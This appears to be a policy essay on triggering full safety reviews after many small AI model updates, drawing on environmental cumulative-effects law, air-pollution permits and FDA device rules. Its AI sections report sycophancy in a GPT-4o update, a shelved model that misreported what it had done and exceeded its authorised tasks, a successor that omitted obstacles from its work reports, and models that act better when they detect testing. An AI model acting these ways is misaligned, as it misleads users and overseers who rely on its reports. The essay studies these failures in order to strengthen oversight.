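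OpenAI often builds such an update from many small adjustments to training. Staff test each adjustment separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it before launch. The April update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

In reinforcement learning, several such rewards shape the model at once, each with its own weight. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

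Suppose, for example, that the main training signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer and the other signals add 2. The net score is -1, so training discourages flattery. Three changes then each raise that score by 0.4. Any one of them brings it to -0.6, and any two bring it to -0.2. All three together bring it to +0.2, and training begins to encourage flattery. Staff who tested the changes one at a time could approve all of them.

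But OpenAI also tested the combined model, and it still launched:

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Passed, since a failure would have blocked the launch | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results |
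| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures didn't show sycophancy in enough detail |

The user trial was misleading. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may tailor its answers to look better to the people judging them without improving them. A test based on approval can therefore give such a model a higher score.

OpenAI made two mistakes. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. It also launched despite a warning from its own testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". A sycophancy test would have helped only if managers had been willing to act on a bad result.

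Full review might not have caught the problem either. OpenAI ran its tests for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, only on models that might be at the frontier. Those models also went through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Red teamers might have come across the flattery, but nothing in the launch process specifically measured it.

By Sunday, two days after the rollout, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed its system prompt, the instructions it receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Rolling back was an option because the previous version was noticeably better. If the flattery had grown evenly over ten updates, going back one version would have removed only about a tenth of it.

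OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and try some updates on volunteers first. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch on qualitative evidence alone, even when user trials look good. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but it responded to that lesson by committing to tell users about subtle changes, not to give every update full review.

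One important change had built up gradually in how people used the model, rather than in its weights. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. The shift raised the risk from flattery, which does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone choosing a recipe.

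### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a point release (an update numbered as a minor revision) it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

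The model had improved in other ways. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. This persistence could be related to the faults, since a more persistent model may also be more willing to get around a restriction, but OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company would keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour.

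Press accounts mention only internal testing, so it isn't clear whether a full review or a light check caught the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the earlier model, has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update to two related models, includes several of the same tests. OpenAI was therefore running alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour by the model itself, on at least some incremental updates.

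The larger difference from 2025 is how OpenAI used the results. At the time of the GPT-4o update, it used its deception tests more to track general progress than to block a launch. In September 2026, tests of similar behaviour helped stop a scheduled release.

### The replacement for GPT-6.1

GPT-6.2 Astra had what amounts to a full review, although its version number suggests a small update. OpenAI released it on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents the delay as time to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, AI self-improvement and safeguards, and outside evaluators also took part in the review.

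This review found some decline. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter commentary on the card, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

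OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 partly because the model communicated poorly about completed work. It then released GPT-6.2 even though that model was somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra on a related measure. OpenAI had tested for the problem, and its decision may have been reasonable, because the decline could be small and the company had strengthened its monitoring. But if staff compare the next update only with GPT-6.2, bio-creep can begin.

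Outside evaluators also disagreed with OpenAI's own tests. On thezvi's reading, the company's biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mix of improvements and declines. On cybersecurity, by contrast, Irregular's tests unexpectedly showed no improvement, although thezvi judged the new model moderately more capable overall.

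These evaluators used different tests, so Sequitur's result doesn't prove that OpenAI's was wrong. But if OpenAI had rerun only its own biology tests as a light check, it could have truthfully reported almost no change without learning that another test suggested a large one.

### Reasons for lighter treatment

Developers often justify a shorter review by relying on an earlier, fuller one. Anthropic did this in August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4, released in May. In an addendum to the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic said the update met neither the compute condition nor the six-month condition for a new comprehensive assessment. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests.

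This was a sound way to deal with accumulation, because Opus 4 had been through a comprehensive assessment and remained the reference version. Its weakness was that Anthropic needed to know how much the model had changed before it could decide whether to measure the change thoroughly.

By contrast, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, describes the company's overall approach to safeguards as "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. That doesn't mean OpenAI skipped any tests. But keeping the same safeguards is a reason for lighter treatment only if they still suit the model, and GPT-5.2 made the largest single gain on Epoch's index in the run of eight OpenAI releases.

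Even a careful check covers only some of the ways people can use a model. In its card for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests capability at the highest reasoning effort to estimate the most the model can do. It runs safety tests, such as those for banned content and mental health, at the lowest setting because that represents most use. Testing safety at the lowest setting is a sensible way to estimate what a typical user will see, but it could miss a problem that appears only when the model reasons for longer. An attacker may choose a higher setting to exploit such a problem.

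A developer can also argue that an update needs no further scrutiny because the model is still below a capability threshold. This argument gets weaker as models approach the threshold. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, for example, is the ability to fully automate the work of a junior, remote-only researcher at the company. No single test measures a whole job, so staff must combine test scores with their own judgement of how the model performs in daily work.

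With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to judge whether a model was below the threshold. A series of small updates makes this harder, because each new model may seem only slightly better than one that staff have already judged to be below it, and the earlier judgement can influence the next.

Anthropic's promise to write sabotage risk reports partly avoids the difficulty of judging whether a model could do a researcher's job. Staff only have to decide whether the model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which is easier because they can test both.

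### Tests that stop registering change

A numerical trigger can stop working altogether when scores are near the maximum, where they barely reflect progress. Suppose a developer requires full review when a model scores at least 10 points above its reference version on a 100-point test. If the reference version scored above 90, no later version can meet that condition. This problem affects triggers based on aggregate change as well as those that compare a model with the previous version.

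Models have already reached or come close to the maximum score on some of the best-known tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A later model could be much better at hacking and still score 100% on ExploitBench, so it would easily meet the EU Code's condition on benchmark scores for lighter treatment.

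When a model's safety score is near perfect, a large increase in unsafe answers may lower it only slightly. If the rate of safe answers to harmful requests drops from 99.9% to 99%, the score falls by less than one point, but the number of unsafe answers rises tenfold. Staff should compare failure rates as well as scores, and they need thousands of test questions to measure failures this rare.

Tests can also miss a change because they leave out the scaffolding users have, such as tools and memory. On some tasks, this scaffolding matters more than a new version of the model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could create safety risks, and a test without tools would not have shown this. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases. A test made of separate questions cannot measure that effect. A model may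 also detect that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use.

When a developer improves its tests, the new results are not comparable with the old ones. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results on a health test that staff had misconfigured. The same day, it said that it had updated some alignment tests, and it added results for GPT-6 Astra to the appendix on two newer models, Sol and Luna. Rerunning the older model on updated tests lets staff separate a change in the model from a change in the test, so a developer that wants to measure a year of accumulated change must keep the last fully reviewed version, with its original scaffolding, and run it through each new set of tests.

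## How environmental assessment handles cumulative effects

Environmental law has dealt with accumulating small changes since the 1970s. Courts in the United States and the European Union have stopped authorities from dividing a large project into parts that each look harmless. Assessors have been much less successful at adding up the effects of separate projects. They often compare each project with an environment that earlier projects have damaged, and many have no limit to judge the total against.

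### A road and the timber it served

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they build, fund or permit. It sorts actions into tiers, much as AI developers sort updates. As the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains, an agency writes a detailed environmental impact statement, the equivalent of full review, for a major action that will significantly affect the environment. If the effects are not significant, or the agency doesn't know whether they are, it writes a shorter environmental assessment. It can skip both for kinds of action that normally have no significant effect. An agency can therefore save a lot of work by dividing a project so that no part looks significant.

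The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that advises on the National Environmental Policy Act, issued regulations in 1978 that addressed cumulative effects. *Cumulative impact* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines a cumulative impact as the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carries them out. The definition includes effects from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

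When an agency judged a single action, the regulations required it to add the effects of other people's projects to those of its own. They also required it to cover some actions in the same impact statement, including connected actions, which depend on one another, and cumulative actions, which are significant only together. In *Alpine Lakes Protection Society v. US Forest Service*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (1993) said the second requirement was meant to stop agencies from dividing a project into parts that are each insignificant but have a substantial effect together.

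In the best-known example, the US Forest Service wanted to build a road into a roadless part of the Nezperce National Forest in Idaho so that companies could cut timber there. According to *Thomas v. Peterson*, a case summary from the association of state highway officials (AASHTO), the agency assessed the road by itself and found no significant impact. It then wrote separate assessments for two timber sales that would use the road. None of the three assessments covered the combined effects of the road and the logging.

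Opponents of the road sued, and in 1985 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on this point. In *Thomas v. Peterson*, Judge Sneed held that the Forest Service had to write one impact statement for the road and the timber sales it was meant to make possible, because neither would have gone ahead without the other. The Forest Service argued that the sales were still too uncertain to analyse, but the court found that they were certain enough to study if they were certain enough to justify building a road.

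The order of decisions also mattered to the court. Once the Forest Service had paid for the road, it could recover most of the cost only by selling timber, so it might approve logging that it would have rejected if it had considered everything at the start. According to *Thomas v. Peterson*, a legal commentary named after the case (Hapke, 1985), this was the first time an appeals court interpreted the Council's rules on connected actions and cumulative effects.

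### Coal mines without a common plan

The duty to assess projects together has limits, which the Supreme Court set out in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Environmental groups wanted the government to prepare a single impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains, a region of 90,000 square miles in four states, before allowing more development there. Justice Powell's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, rejected their demand. The government had a national programme for leasing coal and was deciding on individual mines, but it had no plan for the region. Without one, nobody could predict how much coal companies would mine there, so an impact statement would have had nothing definite to assess.

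The Court did agree that an agency must consider several proposals together if they are pending at the same time and will have "cumulative or synergistic" effects on a region. This requirement doesn't cover a company that files one application, waits for approval and then files the next, because it never has two pending at once. In a footnote, the Court said that the impact statement for the later project would describe the environment as it was by then, including the effects of the earlier project.

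This answer is only partly satisfactory. The later statement would mention the first mine, but officials can ignore the damage that mine did if they ask only how much the second one will change the region. The 1978 definition required them to add the effects of past actions to those of the new one.

Justice Marshall, dissenting in part, thought the Court had also left judges too little power to act early. He argued that if a court can step in only after an agency has made a formal proposal, the agency may use the impact statement to justify a decision it has already made. The Ninth Circuit had a similar worry about the road in Idaho.

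### US law since 2020

The US rule on cumulative effects has changed repeatedly in six years. In July 2020, during Donald Trump's first presidency, the Council rewrote its regulations, repealing the 1978 definition and telling agencies generally to leave out effects that are remote in time or place (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). In April 2022, under President Biden, the Council restored cumulative effects to the regulations.

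On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked the 1977 executive order on which the Council had based its regulations. The Council decided that without the order it had no authority to bind other agencies. It removed all its NEPA regulations through an interim rule in February 2025 and finalized the removal in January 2026. The Act still applies, but each agency now has its own procedures for following it.

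The Supreme Court also narrowed what agencies have to study. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that the board should have looked harder at the extra oil drilling at one end and the extra refining at the other. Kavanaugh (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, disagreed. An agency doesn't have to assess the effects of a separate project, even if its own decision makes that project foreseeable. Courts must also defer to an agency's reasonable decision about which other projects to include.

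The dispute was about oil projects that the railway might encourage, not damage from many past projects. But according to a commentary from ACOEL, a college of environmental lawyers, there is no apparent reason why the same deference shouldn't apply when an agency analyses cumulative effects.

*Seven County* doesn't clearly undo the result in *Thomas*. The railway board in *Seven County* had no power over oil wells or refineries, and other companies would decide whether to build them. In *Thomas*, the Forest Service controlled both the road and the timber sales, and it wanted the road for the timber sales. Kavanaugh accepted that there is a "gray area" when projects are interrelated and close together in time and place, because they may be one project. But the Ninth Circuit in *Thomas* applied regulations that no longer exist, so someone bringing the same case today would have to rely on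 the Act itself or on the agency's own procedures.

The Department of the Interior, which manages much of the country's public land, adopted final NEPA procedures in February 2026 that no longer sort effects into direct, indirect and cumulative. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that officials may analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, but NEPA doesn't require them to. If they do, they must explain where they set the limits of the analysis.

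Sources disagree about whether this is a real change. The Department of the Interior (2026) says it has not altered the range of effects its officials must consider, because the Act never mentioned cumulative effects and even the 1978 definition was about the "incremental impact" of the proposed action. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) says the rule removes the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts. The Sabin Center's reading seems closer to the text. Under the old definition, officials had to add the proposed action's incremental impact to the impacts of other actions, whoever took them. The new procedures let officials decide whether to look at other projects at all.

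Interior did keep its rule on connected actions, which bans splitting a project into parts. The rule largely follows the 1978 version, according to WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026). Interior has therefore kept more of this ban than of the duty to count the effects of other people's projects.

### The European rules

EU law requires an environmental assessment for certain large projects and lets each country decide which smaller ones need one, either case by case or by setting thresholds. Ireland, for example, required an assessment for new forests of at least 70 hectares and for peat extraction of at least 50 hectares. Thresholds like these give developers a reason to keep projects just below them.

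In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, decided in 1999), the EU's Court of Justice found these limits unlawful. They were based only on a project's size, although a small project in a sensitive place can do great damage. They also exempted a whole class of projects from assessment, even if the projects were likely to have significant effects together. Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had ever been assessed, though mechanised extraction had destroyed bogs of conservation value. Neighbouring landowners could also each plant a forest just under the limit. The ruling therefore covers accumulation across several developers as well as one developer deliberately splitting a project.

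The second case, *Ecologistas en Acción* (C-142/07, decided in 2008), was closer to deliberate splitting. Madrid had divided the reconstruction of its M-30 ring road into separate projects. The Court held that a city can't avoid the directive this way, and left the Spanish court to decide whether the works had to be assessed together.

The EU's Habitats Directive is stricter than NEPA about protected nature sites. Authorities must assess any plan or project that is likely to affect a site significantly, either alone or "in combination with other plans or projects". They may normally approve it only if they have established that it won't harm the site's integrity. They can make an exception if the project serves an overriding public interest and has no alternative, but the country must then compensate for the damage. NEPA lets an American agency approve a harmful project if it has properly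 described the harm and decides that the benefits outweigh it.

Boats had dredged for cockles in the Dutch Wadden Sea for many years under licences that the government renewed annually. In the *Waddenzee* case (C-127/02, decided in 2004), the Court of Justice held that each licence could count as a new project requiring its own assessment under the Habitats Directive, even if the fishing was much like the previous year's. The government could approve the fishing only if no reasonable scientific doubt remained about harm to the site.

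### How assessors add up effects

The standard American guide to the method is *Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA*, a handbook that the Council published in 1997. Its introduction blames incremental effects for much of the unwanted environmental change that had continued despite the Act, and says that earlier assessments had concentrated on single projects. In simplified form, the method has five steps:

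1. Choose what to protect, such as the salmon in a river.
2. Set boundaries in space and time that suit the salmon, which usually means the whole river system and several generations of fish.
3. Fix a baseline, the condition with which to compare everything else.
4. Add the effects of past, present and foreseeable actions to those of the new project.
5. Compare the total with a limit, such as the smallest population that can sustain itself.

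An assessor can change the result at any step. For example, draining 30 hectares affects 30% of a 100-hectare marsh but only 0.03% of a 100,000-hectare region. The choice of baseline has an equally large effect and is harder to notice.

Suppose a marsh covers 1,000 hectares, and each of ten projects drains 5% of whatever is left. If H(0) is the original area and H(k) the area after project k, there are two ways to describe the loss:

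loss from the latest project = [H(k−1) − H(k)] / H(k−1)

total loss = [H(0) − H(k)] / H(0)

| After project | Marsh left (hectares) | Loss from the latest project | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 774 | 5% | 23% |
| 9 | 630 | 5% | 37% |
| 10 | 599 | 5% | 40% |

If each assessor uses the current marsh as the baseline, all ten can truthfully report a loss of 5%. In hectares, the projects appear to become less harmful, because the first drains 50 hectares and the tenth only about 32. Comparison with the original marsh shows that two-fifths of it has gone, but not whether that is too much. If the marsh's birds need at least 600 hectares, an assessor who knows this can see that the tenth project takes the marsh below the limit. The same assessor could have warned of this at the ninth project if the developer of the tenth had already applied.

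A limit also makes the baseline matter less. An assessor who compares the remaining 599 hectares with the 600 that the birds need doesn't have to know how large the marsh once was. Its past size still matters for setting the limit, because someone who has only seen a small marsh may set the limit too low. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of scientists tends to treat the fish stocks they saw at the start of their careers as normal, and called this "shifting baseline syndrome".

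Using current conditions as the baseline is sometimes reasonable, because an official deciding on the tenth project can't undo the first nine and needs to know what difference this decision will make. The tenth developer may also feel unfairly treated if its project is the only one refused, even though it does less damage than any of the others. This is a reason to set a limit on total damage before approving the first project, and to decide then how to divide the allowed damage among developers.

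### What happened in practice

The Forest Service kept losing similar cases after *Thomas*. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit found that the agency had broken the law over rebuilding a road and related timber sales in Montana's Kootenai National Forest, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Save the Yaak Comm. v. Block* (1988). A decade later, the same court ruled against the agency over two timber sales on adjacent tracts. According to a case summary from the Council on Environmental Quality, the agency had assessed the sales separately and had not updated one assessment to reflect the logging next door, but the court ruled against it because its water quality survey was outdated. These cases don't show how common such failures were, because courts review only the assessments that someone challenges.

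Reviews have found that ordinary assessments don't handle cumulative effects much better. In *Cumulative effects assessment* (2002), Cooper and Sheate examined 50 British environmental statements. About half mentioned cumulative effects, and fewer than a fifth discussed them.

*The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), by Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig, is the best-known criticism of cumulative effects assessment. Canadian law had required these assessments for about a decade, but Duinker and Greig concluded that continuing them unchanged might do more harm than good. They objected to leaving the work to the developers of individual projects. A mining company wants approval for its own mine, and has little information about other companies' plans and no power over them. Assessors also seldom knew how much damage an ecosystem could take, and they handled future projects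 badly, often counting only those almost certain to go ahead. Duinker and Greig wanted governments to assess whole regions instead.

Practice was still inconsistent a decade later. *The challenges and opportunities in cumulative effects assessment* (Foley et al., 2017) compared how practitioners worked in California, British Columbia, Queensland and New Zealand, which have some of the most developed environmental laws. The practitioners defined an impact differently, so they also differed over the baseline, the boundaries and what counted as significant. Their methods often didn't follow scientific advice. All four places required cumulative assessment in some form, so the weakness lay mostly in how people carried it out.

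British Columbia provides a clear example of how approving projects one at a time can go wrong. The Blueberry River First Nations live in the north-east of the province, where an 1899 treaty protects their right to hunt, fish and trap but allows the government to take up land from time to time for purposes such as mining and logging. Over several decades, the province separately authorised wells, pipelines, roads, logging and other projects. By the time the dispute went to trial, about 85% of the territory at issue lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance.

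In *Yahey v British Columbia* (2021), Justice Emily Burke of the province's Supreme Court ruled that the combined effect of permitted development had infringed the treaty. She did not need to find any single permit unlawful. She asked whether the First Nations' ability to exercise their rights to hunt, fish and trap had been significantly diminished, and rejected the province's argument that it would break the treaty only if it left them with no meaningful right to do so. She also found that the province had no adequate way to consider cumulative effects when it issued permits, even though the First Nations had complained about those effects for years.

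Burke barred the province from authorising activities that would add to the infringement, but suspended that order for six months so the two sides could negotiate. The province didn't appeal. Under a January 2023 agreement, it capped new disturbance from oil and gas at 750 hectares a year in the claim area, reduced logging and promised a C$200 million restoration fund.

Officials had no such limit when they issued the permits. A yearly cap slows accumulation but doesn't stop it, since 750 hectares a year adds up to 7,500 in a decade unless restoration keeps pace. The First Nations could enforce a limit only because their treaty had constitutional protection. Most people affected by many small projects have no comparable right, and neither does anyone affected by gradual changes to an AI model.

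### Which parts apply to AI models

The ban on splitting transfers most directly to AI updates. A simple test, based on *Thomas*, is whether a developer would make one update if it didn't expect to make another. Suppose a company gives a model long-term memory in May mainly so that it can run a shopping service with access to payments in July. Memory is like the road in *Thomas*, and payments are like the timber. If the company is confident enough about the July service to build memory now, it knows enough to assess the two features together. Waiting to assess payments also creates the same pressure as in Idaho, because a company that has spent millions on memory will be reluctant to give up payments.

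But many updates are not parts of a planned project. Twelve monthly rounds of post-training may each be worth doing alone, and staff may not know in March what they will train in September. Such updates are more like the separate coal mines in *Kleppe*, so a ban on splitting projects wouldn't apply to them. A developer needs a fixed reference version to see their combined effect, just as an assessor needs to know the original size of the marsh. A trigger that compares each update only with the previous version misses the total change, as the ten assessors did when each reported a loss of 5%.

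Environmental practice also shows that measuring total change isn't enough without a limit. Many ecosystems have no agreed limit, although some US air pollution permit rules add up changes in emissions and compare the total with a fixed number. AI developers have an advantage because their frameworks already contain capability thresholds. That advantage is limited because developers already struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is harder than checking a satellite image to see whether 600 hectares of marsh remain.

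Duinker and Greig's main complaint hardly applies to an AI developer, because the same company plans and makes every update to its model. Ireland's problem, in which many landowners each stay below the limit, arises mainly when outside businesses fine-tune a model or build their own scaffolding around it. No single developer can control the combined risk from several companies' models, which would need something closer to the regional assessments that Duinker and Greig wanted.

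The same control removes a check that exists in environmental law. US agencies also assess their own projects, but opponents of the Forest Service's road in Idaho could sue, and a judge read the agency's documents. Outside the EU, if a company wrongly classifies a model update as minor, often no one will have a similar power to reopen the decision.

A developer can also undo a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, faster than anyone can restore a marsh. This is a good reason to accept more uncertainty about each update than about a dam, provided that staff notice the problem and the developer hasn't published the weights.

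Another difference is that a marsh's original condition is valuable, so a 40% loss is harmful in itself, while a model's original weakness isn't valuable in the same way. Users may want a large increase in its abilities. Developers would therefore be wrong to treat total change in capability as damage, or to cap it at a fixed number of points a year, as British Columbia did with hectares. A large total change is better treated as a reason for full review, which may well end in approval. The environmental comparison fits safeguards better, because a falling refusal rate is a loss of something worth protecting, and a developer could reasonably set a minimum for it.

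The effects of model updates often can't be added together the way hectares can, because updates interact. Environmental assessors face this problem too, since two pollutants can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, and assessors often have to estimate the total from incomplete records. An AI developer can avoid adding up the effects of each update by testing the newest version alongside the last fully reviewed one, since the difference includes any interactions that the tests can detect.

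## Full review triggered by total change

An aggregate-change trigger requires a full review once a new version differs by a set amount from the last fully reviewed one. With a limit of 5 points on Epoch's index, OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro would have needed two full reviews, while a 5-point limit on each separate step would have required none. US rules for factories, medical devices and nuclear plants already contain parts of this approach, but they also have gaps that an AI rule would need to avoid.

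### Designing the trigger

The developer first has to choose what to measure. Capability alone isn't enough, because safeguards and exposure can also drift. A reasonable set might include scores on tests of dangerous skills, the share of harmful requests the model answers, and the number of people who use it. Let x(r) be one of these measurements for the last fully reviewed version and x(k) the same measurement for the new one. Test scores suit a limit on the difference, while quantities that tend to multiply suit a limit on the ratio. A full review is due if any measurement passes its limit:

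x(k) − x(r) ≥ t, or x(k) / x(r) ≥ q.

Suppose q is 2 for harmful requests. If the share that the model answers rises from 2% to 4%, a review is due, even though the refusal rate has fallen only from 98% to 96%.

The reference version should be the whole system that staff reviewed, including its scaffolding. Suppose that system scored 40. A year later, a new version with better scaffolding scores 58, and the old weights would score 52 with that scaffolding. A developer that tests both versions with the new scaffolding will find a gain of 6 points, but the system people can use has gained 18 since its review. The 18-point gain should count towards the limit, although the 6-point comparison is useful for working out where the gain came from.

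A lower limit allows less unreviewed change but requires more frequent reviews. At the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a 5-point limit would require a full review roughly every four months, and a 10-point limit about every nine. The limit also has to be no larger than the safety margin after allowing for test error. If the reviewed version was 12 points below a danger level and the test may be wrong by 5, any limit above 7 could allow a dangerous version to be released without a full review.

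Between full reviews, every update gets a light check, and staff record how far the new version is from the reference version, which changes only with a full review. As total change nears the limit, they can book outside evaluators. The developer could release an urgent security fix immediately, but its effects would still count toward the total.

The developer has to keep this record, because nobody else has all its versions and test results. An outside body should hold a copy, because otherwise the developer could change the reference version or drop an inconvenient test without anyone noticing.

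### OpenAI's releases under a 5-point limit

The table applies a 5-point limit to Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's record-setting models. It assumes that GPT-5 had a full review, and that each later model that reached the limit also had one and became the new reference version.

| Model | Index | Last fully reviewed version | Points above it | Full review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | GPT-5 | 0.5 | No |
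| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | GPT-5 | 3.8 | No |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | GPT-5 | 4.7 | No |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | GPT-5 | 5.9 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.4 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.1 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.8 | No |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.4 | Yes |

The trigger requires a full review in February 2026, six months after GPT-5, and another 11 weeks later. The second interval is shorter because the gains came faster in spring. Both dates stay the same if all the models released on one day are treated as a single update.

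The choice of limit changes which models get reviewed. A 4-point limit would have triggered reviews of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, while a 6-point limit would have triggered a review of only GPT-5.4.

Small revisions to the index could also change which releases trigger a full review. GPT-5.2 Pro missed the 5-point limit by less than 0.3 points. If it had scored 0.3 points higher, the first review would have come eight weeks earlier. If GPT-5.5 Pro had scored half a point lower and GPT-5.3 Codex had stayed the same, there would have been no second review. Scores differ between Epoch AI's editions of the index by more than either amount. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.4 in the edition used for the table and 154.0 in another. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch listed GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, compared with 161.3 in the table.

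A developer can reduce this problem by taking both scores from the same edition and lowering the limit to allow for error. If revisions can move a score by a point, a developer that wants to catch every 5-point change should order a review at 4 points. Once a model has reached the limit, the review should stay due even if a later edition lowers the model's score.

One practical difficulty with this example is that a trigger requires a score before release, but outside scores often arrive afterwards. Epoch's table lists pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, however, so early outside testing seems possible if the developer cooperates. Another difficulty is that GPT-5.3 Codex was a programming model. If its review covered mainly programming risks, the model would be a poor reference version for GPT-5.4, a general model that scored 6.2 points above GPT-5. OpenAI would then have needed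 to review GPT-5.4 as well.

### Air pollution permits

Under the US Clean Air Act, a large factory needs a full permit review before it makes a change that significantly increases its emissions. For nitrogen oxides, the usual limit is 40 tons a year. The regulator looks first at the increase from the project itself, then at the net change across the site. To calculate the net change, it adds other increases from roughly the past five years and subtracts cuts. It leaves out increases that it already took into account when issuing such a permit, so a full review restarts the count.

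The factory needs the review only if both figures reach 40 tons. Netting can therefore exempt a large project, but it can't trigger review of a series of small ones. A 60-ton project avoids review if the factory has cut 25 tons elsewhere, because the net increase is 35 tons. A factory that completes one 30-ton project a year for three years also avoids review, although it has added 90 tons, because no single project reaches 40 tons.

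The Environmental Protection Agency tries to prevent deliberate splitting by counting projects as one if they are substantially related, technically or economically. It adopted this interpretation in 2009 but put it into effect only in 2018. It presumes that projects at least three years apart are unrelated. The agency can treat the three 30-ton projects as a single 90-ton project if they are stages of one expansion, but not if each makes sense independently.

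Congress wrote a stricter rule for areas with serious ozone pollution. The rule adds up a plant's net emissions increases over any five consecutive calendar years and requires a permit review if the total exceeds 25 tons. A plant that adds 10 tons a year reaches 30 tons in the third year and needs a review.

Even this rule allows slow growth, because increases more than five years old no longer count. A factory that adds 5 tons a year never adds more than 25 tons in any five-year period, but it adds 100 tons over 20 years. An AI rule should therefore count all change since the last full review.

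### Medical devices

Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on changes to existing devices, a manufacturer should compare a changed device with the version the agency last cleared. It can make several changes without a new submission, but it should assess each one separately and then consider them together. It needs a new clearance once the changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it decides they couldn't, it keeps its reasoning on file, and an inspector can ask to see it.

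This trigger is based on total change but has no numerical threshold. It stops a company from moving the reference version with its own uncleared changes, but it depends on the quality of the last clearance, which was the weakness in the metal-on-metal hip case. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting an expanded light check as a full review.

A 2022 law also lets the FDA approve some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring, both separately and together. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Under the law, a company that wants to show its device is equivalent to one with such a plan must compare it with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan.

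Feng and colleagues noticed a weakness in the FDA's 2019 proposal for a similar scheme. A manufacturer has good reason to list as many future changes as the agency will accept, but reviewers know less about each change as the list gets broader.

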